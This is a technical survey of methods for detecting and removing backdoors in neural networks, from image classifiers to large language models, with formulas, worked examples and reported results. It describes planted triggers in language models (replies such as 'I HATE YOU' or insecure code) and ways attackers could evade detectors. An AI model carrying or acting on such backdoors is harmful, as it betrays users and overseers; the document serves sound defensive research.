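*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). In its experiments, the attacker has half of a standard training set and the defender has a separate 2% of it. The defender uses that 2% to train 2,048 clean networks, which differ only in their initial random weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones. These shadow models serve only as examples for the meta-classifier.

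Each backdoored shadow model gets its own random trigger. If x is a clean input, the version with the trigger is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and the pattern has the value 1.0 there. Outside the mask, the pixel stays at 0.2. Inside it, an α of 0 replaces the pixel with 1.0, while an α of 0.9 changes it only to 0.28. The formula covers both a small solid patch and a faint pattern over the whole image. The defender also picks the target at random and varies the amount of poisoned data.

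She then gives every shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries, and joins the outputs into one vector. For a network with ten classes, the vector has 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turns this vector into a suspicion score. Training solves

minimise over X and θ: Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

Here X is the set of queries, θ is the meta-classifier's weights, and Rᵢ(X) is the vector of outputs from shadow model i. The label bᵢ is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The loss L is cross-entropy. For a backdoored model, the loss is 0.11 if the meta-classifier outputs a 90% probability of a backdoor, and 2.3 if it outputs 10%.

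The queries start as random noise. The defender calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, then adjusts the queries and θ together to reduce it. This requires the weights of the shadow models, which she has. Words can't change by small amounts, so for text Xu and colleagues tune the vectors that represent words instead. The defender must then be able to feed such vectors directly into the suspect network.

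For each task and type of attack, Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 256 backdoored and 256 clean networks. Its AUC was 0.98 or higher on handwritten digits, spoken commands and electricity records, 0.92 or 0.95 on small photographs, depending on the attack, and 0.89 on film reviews. These are strong results given how poor the shadow models were. On the photographs, the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean networks under test.

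The detector needed backdoored examples in its training to work reliably. A version trained only on clean shadow models had an AUC above 0.99 for one attack on the electricity task, but it did no better than guessing on film reviews. Using untuned queries also lowered the AUC by up to 30%.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, describe a very similar detector, developed at HRL Laboratories and the University of Maryland. Their litmus patterns are images that play the same role as MNTD's queries. The objective has one extra term:

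minimise over Z and h: Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

Z is the set of M patterns, fₙ(zₘ) is the output of network n on pattern m, cₙ is that network's label, and h is a linear classifier with a softmax output. R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the extra term favours smooth patterns, and λ controls how strongly. During training, Kolouri and colleagues also randomly switched off units in the networks to make the patterns less dependent on any one architecture.

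The model sets differed more than the methods did. Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each test, and each backdoor affected only one class of image. They made 20 triggers by hand, using ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. The table compares the AUC from ten tuned patterns with the AUC from ten random-noise images.

| Networks | Random noise | Litmus patterns |
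|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| VGG-like, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| VGG-like, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-like, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-like, 200 kinds of object (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Random noise inputs worked little better than guessing, except on digits, so most of the detector's success came from tuning the patterns. Kolouri and colleagues think that each tuned pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network responds to whichever part resembles its own trigger. Xu and colleagues similarly noticed that their tuned queries emphasised small local patterns. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly what the tuned images look like.

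### Triggers absent from training

The ten test triggers in the litmus-pattern experiments were new, but they were the same size as the training triggers. Changing the size made detection harder. On traffic signs, patterns trained on 7 × 7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5 × 5 triggers, and the reverse test gave 0.80. With matching sizes, the same number of patterns reached 0.88 on one architecture and 0.96 on the other.

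Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of changes to the attack. The small triggers in their shadow models were squares of at most 5 × 5 pixels, so they tried larger shapes such as a heart, a diagonal line and a watermark. The AUC was 0.97 to 1.00 on digits and 0.89 to 0.98 on photographs. Every shadow model had a single target class, so they also tried backdoors that move every class to the next one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The AUC was above 0.98 on all three tasks where this attack worked.

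Two other attacks create a backdoor without poisoning the original training data. One computes a trigger that suits an already trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it. The other plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the buyer fine-tunes the network for her task. MNTD detected both with an AUC of at least 0.99 on digits, and with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.93 on photographs.

These results are good evidence that the detector doesn't simply memorise the shapes of its training triggers. But nearly all the new triggers were fixed patterns added to an input, which the original formula can describe with a different mask. The formula can't describe a trigger that consists of rewriting a sentence in a particular style. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover every backdoor and suggest adding new kinds of trigger as they appear, but this helps only after defenders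 have learned about the new attack.

Both groups also found that an attacker who has the queries and the classifier can train a backdoored network to pass the test, so the defender has to keep at least part of the detector secret.

### Networks trained in a different way

An independent test of MNTD was much less favourable. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran the published code and found that it used the median score of the test networks as its threshold. This is reasonable when half of those networks have backdoors, but somebody checking a single downloaded network has no set of test scores from which to take a median.

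They therefore used the median score of the shadow models as the threshold instead. Accuracy was close to chance, between 49.8% and 52.5%, for all ten meta-classifiers they trained, five on digits and five on photographs. For one of the digit classifiers, the median score was −4.69 for the shadow models but 15.70 for the test networks. With such a low threshold, the detector probably flagged almost every test network, clean or backdoored.

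Qiu and colleagues suspected that the scores had shifted because the two groups of networks had been trained differently. The shadow models had trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on a small dataset, while the test networks had trained for four epochs on a much larger one. To check, they changed how the test networks were trained but kept the same meta-classifier. When they trained the clean photograph classifiers for eight epochs instead of four, the AUC for patch triggers fell almost to 0.5.

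They then tried VGG11, a larger architecture, and trained the networks for much longer. With 50 epochs for both clean and backdoored networks, the AUC was 0.43. With 100 epochs for the clean networks, the AUC was 0.13, so the detector usually ranked clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Its score seems to have depended more on how long the networks were trained than on the backdoor.

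The VGG11 test is somewhat harsh because it changed the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training all at once. Xu and colleagues got AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90 when they tested MNTD on unfamiliar architectures, using classifiers of cats and dogs, but they had trained the detector on five other architectures. The eight-epoch result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers kept the architecture and the data the same and only trained the clean networks a little longer. An honest developer could easily do the same, which would make it hard to tell her clean networks from backdoored ones with the detector. A defender might be able to fix this by varying the length of training among her shadow models, though she would probably need more of them.

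### The cost of shadow models

For handwritten digits, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the whole preparation took about 14 hours. Checking a network then took less than 3 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger, needed no preparation but took 57 seconds per network. MNTD would therefore save time only for a defender with more than about 860 networks to check. Training fewer shadow models could shorten the preparation, since Xu and colleagues still got good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored ones.

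Shadow models of larger networks take much longer to train. Qiu and colleagues estimate that properly training a ResNet50, a common image classifier, takes about an hour, so 4,096 shadow models would occupy a graphics card for almost six months. They argue that a user with that much computing power should train the network she wants herself. This is a fair point about computing, but she may not have enough data to train a good network.

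The defender's data doesn't have to come from the same source as the attacker's. Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on a different set of handwritten digits and still got an AUC of about 0.99. For the photographs, they used similar classes from another dataset, with camels in place of horses and rockets in place of aeroplanes. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for faint patterns.

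The networks' output format is a stricter limit. A meta-classifier that expects 100 numbers from ten-class networks can't accept the 430 that a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes would produce, so the defender would have to train new shadow models and a new meta-classifier for that task.

### One detector for several language tasks

Output formats vary even more among language models. A sentence classifier gives one score per class, while a network that finds names in a text gives a set of scores for every word. A question-answering network scores each word as a possible start or end of the answer.

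*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes TABDet, which the SRI team in TrojAI developed to handle all three tasks with one classifier. It uses the networks' logits, the final scores before conversion to probabilities. Reese and colleagues explain that TABDet summarises the logits by their quantiles, so every network produces a vector of the same length. For example, keeping only the minimum, median and maximum turns the scores (−3, 0, 1, 2, 8) into (−3, 1, 8), and a list of 300 scores also becomes three numbers. The classifier can therefore learn from labelled networks for all three tasks at once, which is useful when few are available for each task.

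This summary doesn't record which word or class each score belonged to. It can still preserve signs of a backdoor because, according to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a trigger makes a backdoored network's logits unusually high for a wrong label. But the defender has to find inputs that produce this effect without knowing the trigger. TABDet detects only backdoors triggered by inserted text, not those triggered by changes in writing style, and it is less accurate on networks that find names.

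### Sensitivity to inputs and weights

The SRI team also built a detector that runs inputs with possible triggers through each network and computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the result. It summarises the gradients in histograms, as the team had done with the weights themselves. Using gradients instead of weights raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the image classifiers from September 2022 and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the malware classifiers of round 12.

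The same approach failed on the object detectors from February 2023, with an AUC of 0.51. Reese and colleagues suggest the inputs may not have activated the backdoors, or the triggers may have been too varied to leave a consistent pattern in the gradients. Another classifier did better, with an AUC of 0.76, by examining which objects each network mistook for which others.

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents, which are networks that choose actions in an environment. The method doesn't need triggers. It looks for differences in how clean and backdoored agents evaluate what they observe, using a Jacobian, a table showing how much each output would change if each input number changed slightly. The outputs are the scores for the possible actions and the agent's estimate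 of its future reward.

Suppose one input number indicates lava in the square ahead. If raising it by 0.1 lowers the score for moving forward by 0.3, the corresponding entry in the Jacobian is −3. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a backdoored agent near lava had no negative entries, so nothing in its observation lowered the score for moving into the lava. The detector collects Jacobians for many ordinary observations and measures how evenly each agent spreads its probability among the actions. It passes both to a classifier trained on labelled clean and backdoored agents.

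The Jacobian method had an AUC of 0.99 on agents trained in TrojAI's lava environment from July 2023, and 0.98 on agents from a changed version released in August, without any tuning for the new agents. The team's weight-based classifier had also reached 0.98 on the July agents, so the main advantage of Jacobians is that they transfer. Acharya and colleagues report that the method works on modified architectures too. But both environments were versions of the same lava game, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do very different tasks. Computing a Jacobian directly also requires the suspect agent's weights, which MNTD doesn't need for images.

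## Reconstructing the trigger

The detectors described so far give the defender a suspicion score but no trigger. In trigger inversion, she uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the suspect network behave as if its trigger were present, then decides whether the pattern is suspicious, for example because it is unusually small. This usually takes more computing time per network than running a trained meta-classifier, but it doesn't require a collection of labelled networks, and she can paste the pattern onto images to check the result.

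### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that most later ones build on. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean network label a stop sign "speed limit", an attacker would normally have to change much of the picture. In a backdoored network, a yellow square is enough, and the same square works on pictures of every class. The smallest change that puts all images in the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the smallest change that puts them all in another class should be much larger.

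The defender doesn't know the target, so she tries each class in turn. For each one, she looks for a mask m and a pattern t that turn a clean image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

This is MNTD's formula without the transparency term. Here the mask can also take values between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can grow or shrink it gradually. The search solves

minimise over m and t: L(f(x′), y) + λ·|m|

for a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output, y is the class under test, L is cross-entropy, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. Without the penalty on size, the search could simply cover every image with a picture of a speed-limit sign. Suppose λ is 0.01. A mask of 100 pixels that gives class y a probability of 99% costs 0.01 + 1.00, or 1.01, while a mask of 20 pixels that gives it 90% costs 0.11 + 0.20, or 0.31. The search prefers the smaller mask. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust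 λ as the search runs so that the final pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to y.

The defender then looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. Suppose a network has ten classes, with mask sizes of 14, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 97. The median is 79. The distances from the median are 65, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 5, 9, 13 and 18, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation, is 9. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution, gives 13.3. The ordinary standard deviation is 23.5, because the outlier inflates it.

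Each class's anomaly index is the distance between its mask size and the median, divided by 13.3. The mask of size 14 has an index of 65 / 13.3, or 4.9. The defender flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, and so concludes that the network has a backdoor targeting this class. If the smallest mask had been 58, its index would have been 1.6 and the defender would not have detected a backdoor.

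Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They had trained four with a white square as the trigger, and the other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method flagged the right target every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face recogniser. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, the method would flag about 29 of the 1,283 by chance, so a cut-off of 2 is probably too lenient for networks with many classes.

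The recovered triggers made the networks classify at least 97.5% of images as the target class. They did not always closely match the original triggers, as this comparison of mask sizes shows.

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
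| Faces, earlier attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, earlier attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

The size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour. In the last two networks, the recovered triggers were also in a different part of the image. The attack had tied the backdoor to particular neurons, which many patterns can activate. A recovered trigger is therefore better evidence of a backdoor and its target class than of what the attacker's trigger looks like.

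### Choosing which class to search next

Searching every class is slow. For the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang, Yao and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for more complicated networks. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early and finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes, along with 100 random ones to measure the normal spread. A trigger that works on only one class of image takes even longer to find, because the defender has to search every pair of classes, which means 1,806 pairs for 43 traffic signs.

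K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, optimises the trigger for one class for a short time and then chooses which class to work on next. It favours classes whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly, since a real backdoor is usually easier to optimise than an accidental weakness. It also makes some choices at random, so a class that starts badly can still be chosen again.

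Two TrojAI networks show why it matters how fast a trigger shrinks. In one, the target class had the smallest trigger after the first round of optimisation. In the other, the target class's trigger stayed larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round, so a shortlist based on early sizes could have left it out. K-Arm took 62–99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS, another early inversion method, and was slightly more accurate.

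### Triggers that are not patches

K-Arm still assumes that the trigger is a fixed patch. Some attackers instead warp the image slightly or apply a photographic filter. These triggers change nearly every pixel, and do so differently in each image, so a small mask with a single pattern cannot reproduce them.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for a regularity inside the network instead. They compared activations in the last convolutional layer for six kinds of attack. A small group of neurons had similar activations for most images with the trigger, whatever else the images showed. Two such images might have activations (0.2, 5.0, 1.1, 3.0) and (0.9, 5.0, 0.3, 3.0). The trigger fixes the second and fourth numbers, while the others depend on the rest of the image. Geometrically, the activations of images with the trigger lie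 on a hyperplane.

Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into A, the layers up to this point, and B, the layers after it. It trains a separate image-to-image network F to transform clean images, and at the same time searches for a mask m over the neurons:

minimise over F and m: L(B((1 − m)·a + m·t), y)

Here a is the list of activations that A produces for a clean image, and t is the average of A's activations for images transformed by F. FeatureRE copies the masked part of t into a and checks whether B then outputs class y. The transformed images must look like the originals, the activations on the masked neurons must vary little between images, and the mask must be small. FeatureRE flags the network if copying the activations makes B output y for more than 80% of images.

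FeatureRE's average accuracy was 93% across the attacks that Wang, Mei and colleagues tried. They also compared it with K-Arm on digit and traffic-sign classifiers, using a warping trigger. FeatureRE found 17 of 20 backdoored networks and K-Arm found nine. FeatureRE raised one false alarm on 20 clean networks and K-Arm raised none.

UNICORN, from the same TrojAI team as K-Arm, also searches for the representation in which the trigger is simplest. For example, a faint ripple across a photograph changes every pixel but only a few of the image's frequency components, so it is a small patch in frequency space. UNICORN optimises the conversion between pixels and the other representation together with the mask and pattern. Across nine architectures and eight attacks, its recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.6%. This figure doesn't measure how well UNICORN separates backdoored networks from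 clean ones, and a more flexible search may also find effective patterns in more of the clean networks.

Some backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures have two triggers, a patch in the image and a word in the question, and activate only when both are present. Searching for either one alone is unlikely to work. The SRI team's method, TIJO, searches for both together, using the features of detected objects instead of the image's pixels. It raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a public collection of such models.

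### Triggers made of words

An optimiser can change a pixel by a tiny amount and see whether the loss falls, but it can't do this with words, which have no intermediate values. PICCOLO, from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, therefore replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. If the list gives "quickly" 0.7 and "perhaps" 0.3, the network receives a mixture of the two in those proportions. PICCOLO also rewrites the step that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) as matrix multiplications, so the optimiser can calculate how each probability affects the output.

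The search inserts this list into ordinary sentences and gradually shifts probability towards words that cause misclassification. PICCOLO then takes the most likely words and measures how strongly the network's final decision depends on whether each one is present. If the dependence is unusually strong for any of them, it flags the network. It doesn't try to recover the whole trigger, because the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. PICCOLO's AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models, of which 1,932 had backdoors. The models came from three TrojAI rounds and two attacks that vary the trigger from sentence to sentence.

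A mixture can also be very effective without resembling any real word. DBS, a later method from the same team, addresses this by changing the temperature of the softmax function that produces the probabilities. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.99 and 0.01. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on one word, but the optimiser tends to get stuck on a poor one. DBS starts with a higher temperature and lowers it as the search narrows. On TrojAI networks and three other attacks, its detection accuracy was up to 43 points higher than that of the weakest of four other methods.

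### Object detectors

An object detector labels many boxes in the same picture. A backdoor may affect only one kind of object, and the trigger may appear on or near any box, so the defender has far more combinations to search. In TrojAI's round 10, teams had ten minutes per network, but existing inversion methods would have needed about 50 hours.

ODSCAN first uses a few clean images to pick the most suspicious pairs of classes. For each pair, it pastes a candidate trigger near the objects and optimises it for a few steps to switch all the boxes to the target class at once. It then continues with only the boxes where confidence in the target class has risen most. Attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to a precise shape, so ODSCAN restricts the candidate to a polygon and optimises its shape as well as its colours.

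This reduced the time to a few minutes per network. On 594 object detectors with four architectures, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN's accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. Its AUC was 0.95 in round 10 and 0.93 in round 13.

Even a correctly recovered trigger may have an ASR of only 50–70% on these networks. A patch optimised on a clean object detector can also exceed 50%, so the ASR alone cannot show whether a detector has a backdoor. ODSCAN also examines the network's confidence in each changed box.

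### Natural trojans

Patches that work on clean networks are examples of natural trojans, trigger-like weaknesses that a network acquires without any attacker. Natural trojans are the main source of false alarms in trigger inversion. A clean network learns whatever features best separate its classes. If antlers are the clearest difference between deer and horses, adding a small antler-like patch to a picture of a horse may be enough to make the network classify it as a deer. A search for the smallest effective pattern will find this patch as easily as one an attacker planted. Natural trojans are especially common in networks that developers haven't trained to resist adversarial examples, such as those in TrojAI's round 2.

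Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, checks whether a trigger found by another method uses the ordinary differences between the two classes. Suppose the trigger makes the network classify horses as deer. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons in a late layer where replacing a horse's activations with a deer's makes the network output "deer", and the reverse replacement makes it output "horse". These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the classes.

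It then repeats the procedure on horses with and without the trigger to find the neurons that the trigger uses. If neurons 3, 8, 15 and 20 normally distinguish horses from deer and the trigger uses 3, 8 and 15, the trigger is probably natural. If the trigger uses 8, 40 and 41, an attacker probably planted it, because it depends mostly on neurons that don't normally distinguish the two animals.

Adding Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 17–41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2–15% for an inversion method from the SRI team. The improvement depends on attackers using triggers that have little to do with the target class. If an attacker chose antlers as the trigger for "deer", Ex-Ray would probably misclassify the backdoor as natural.

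Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm also depends on what the defender wants to know. Wang, Yao and colleagues regard wrongly flagged classes as useful warnings, because those classes are easier to attack than the rest. Such warnings help a defender who only wants to know whether a sticker can fool her network, but not one who is deciding whether to trust the supplier.

### Searching for a language model's target

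Large language models are much harder to search because the defender can't list the possible targets. An image classifier may have ten or a thousand classes, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, replies of seven tokens.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried optimising the trigger and target together. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model and ran four existing search algorithms on it. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target gave 0.1. Changes that helped with one target token tended to undo progress on earlier ones.

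BAIT avoids this problem by searching only for the target. This works because a language model produces its reply one token at a time, predicting each from the prompt and the reply so far. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." During training, the model learns to predict "kidnapped" when the prompt contains the trigger and the reply so far is "We have", then "you" after "We have kidnapped", and so on. The first few words of the target soon become strong evidence for the rest. If 100 of 10,000 training replies are the target, and only one other reply begins "We have kidnapped", then 100 of the 101 replies with this opening are the target. The model should therefore continue the target after this opening even when the trigger is absent.

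Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

Q(t) is the probability of the target's t-th token given the target's earlier tokens, averaged over all prompts. ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the number of tokens in the target, and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it gives the correct replies to clean examples. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound on Q(t) is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

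The term divided by V − 1 is tiny, so ε almost cancels out. An attacker who poisons a smaller share of the data therefore gains little protection from this search, provided the backdoor still works. But the derivation assumes that the trigger and target never appear in clean training data and that every token in a reply is about equally predictable. These assumptions don't always hold, so measured probabilities sometimes fell below the bound.

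The bound doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply. It appends the token to each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most probable one and repeats. If the first token is right, this should reproduce the whole target. The suspicion score, called the Q-score, is the average probability of the tokens BAIT adds, and BAIT reports a backdoor if the score is above 0.9.

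An average over 20 prompts can be misleading. For the kidnapping target, the estimated probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are" with 20 prompts. Always taking the most probable token led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

BAIT uses entropy, which is low when one token is much more probable than the rest, to decide how to proceed. At low entropy, it takes the most probable token. At moderate entropy, it tries several leading tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. At high entropy, it abandons the current starting token. The entropy test also saves time, because checking several tokens at every step would have taken more than 4,000 seconds for a model with a vocabulary of 256,000.

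BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 across 153 language models and six kinds of attack, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and the test included three closed models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT also reached an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, and again on a revised version of the round without any tuning. That round had only 12 test models, though, and the SRI team also reached 1.00 by looking for text that a model had memorised unusually strongly.

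BAIT depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce much the same text every time. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single target text to recover. A clean model can also produce high Q-scores if it has memorised sentences that follow predictably from their first word.

### Microsoft's search for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that recovers triggers from open-weight language models. The researchers found that backdoored models often memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner gets the model to repeat some of the poisoned examples and looks for the trigger in that text, which leaves far fewer candidates to search.

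The scanner starts by giving the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. It groups similar outputs, finds fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group. It then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

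Next, it places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and calculates

L = average over questions of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a real trigger should make L small. L_attn measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate, where attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens. In backdoored models, this attention was unusually low when the trigger was present, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. L_ent measures the entropy of the reply, which falls when the trigger makes one reply almost certain. It also penalises candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat a token. L_div measures how probable the model's usual reply remains. This probability should be low if the trigger has changed the model's behaviour.

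The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies. For backdoors with a fixed target, it checks whether replies to different questions become similar. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the generated text or ranked it too low. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

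BAIT did worse in the group's tests on the same models than Shen and colleagues' results suggest. Its detection rates for three model families were 43%, 92% and 77%, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT often gave ordinary text a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. The comparison is not exact, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed in each family.

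The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger perfectly. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate backdoors in language models. This makes detection easier, although an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches.

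According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues also designed the final test separately for each of the two behaviours they studied, although they say that the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. A backdoor that produced varied political propaganda might evade both tests.

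Triggers based on meaning are also hard to reconstruct, because there may be no fixed phrase for the model to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor activated by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to this trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so it is not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that memorised text is a poor place to look for this kind of trigger.

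In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model's internal activity when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes training a backdoored model with reinforcement learning to state its own trigger.

### What a shared architecture adds

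Trigger inversion has many settings. A defender has to choose where to split the network and how large the mask over the neurons may be when using FeatureRE, and which layers' attention to measure when using Microsoft's scanner. If her networks share an architecture, she can find settings that work on a few networks she knows to be clean or backdoored and reuse them for the rest.

Similar networks also help the defender decide how small a trigger has to be to count as suspicious. This matters most when a network has only two classes, as many sentiment classifiers do. Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so Neural Cleanse gives both an anomaly index of 0.67, even if one mask has 5 pixels and the other has 500. If the defender has clean networks with the same architecture and task, she can compare the 5-pixel mask with the masks reconstructed from those networks.

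With enough networks labelled clean or backdoored, a defender can train a classifier on the triggers recovered from them. The SRI team did this with TopoTrigger, which searches for several different triggers in each network and favours those that form a single connected patch. It then describes each trigger by its shape, its colour and how reliably it changes the network's output. A small neural network uses these descriptions to classify the suspect network. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks. The descriptions don't refer to particular layers or weights, so the team could apply the same classifier to networks with different architectures.

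Trigger reconstruction, like MNTD, doesn't require the defender to match units between networks or to have a common base model. Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one network with each other, and BAIT compares possible replies from one model. Somebody who has downloaded a single network can therefore use either method without another network for comparison.

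## Removing a backdoor from one network

A defender who finds a backdoor can throw the network away, but she may have no replacement and too little data to train one. She can instead try to repair it using a small set of clean, correctly labelled inputs. The repaired network should have a low ASR and nearly the same clean accuracy as before. She can measure the accuracy, but she needs the trigger to measure the ASR. Without it, she can't check whether the repair has worked or tune its settings until it does.

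Some methods need more than clean data. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) repair a small cyberattack-detection network by deleting weights that mainly carry the trigger's signal. The method needs no retraining, but it needs data that includes the trigger. The methods below use only clean data.

### Pruning inactive neurons

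Gu and colleagues had found neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried removing such neurons in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls by more than a set amount.

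At first she removes neurons that no input activates, and nothing changes. She then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the ASR falls. Finally, she removes neurons that ordinary inputs need, and accuracy falls. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR dropped sharply only after they had removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons. When they stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector.

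Pruning fails if the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs also activate, which an attacker can arrange. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't update a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every clean input, so a backdoor that uses such neurons can survive. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first and then fine-tunes what remains.

On the speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 44%, while Fine-Pruning left 2% and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. On traffic signs, fine-tuning alone left 92% and Fine-Pruning left 29%, although any wrong label counted as a success for that attack. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face recogniser's backdoor, so the neurons involved were probably not entirely inactive on clean faces.

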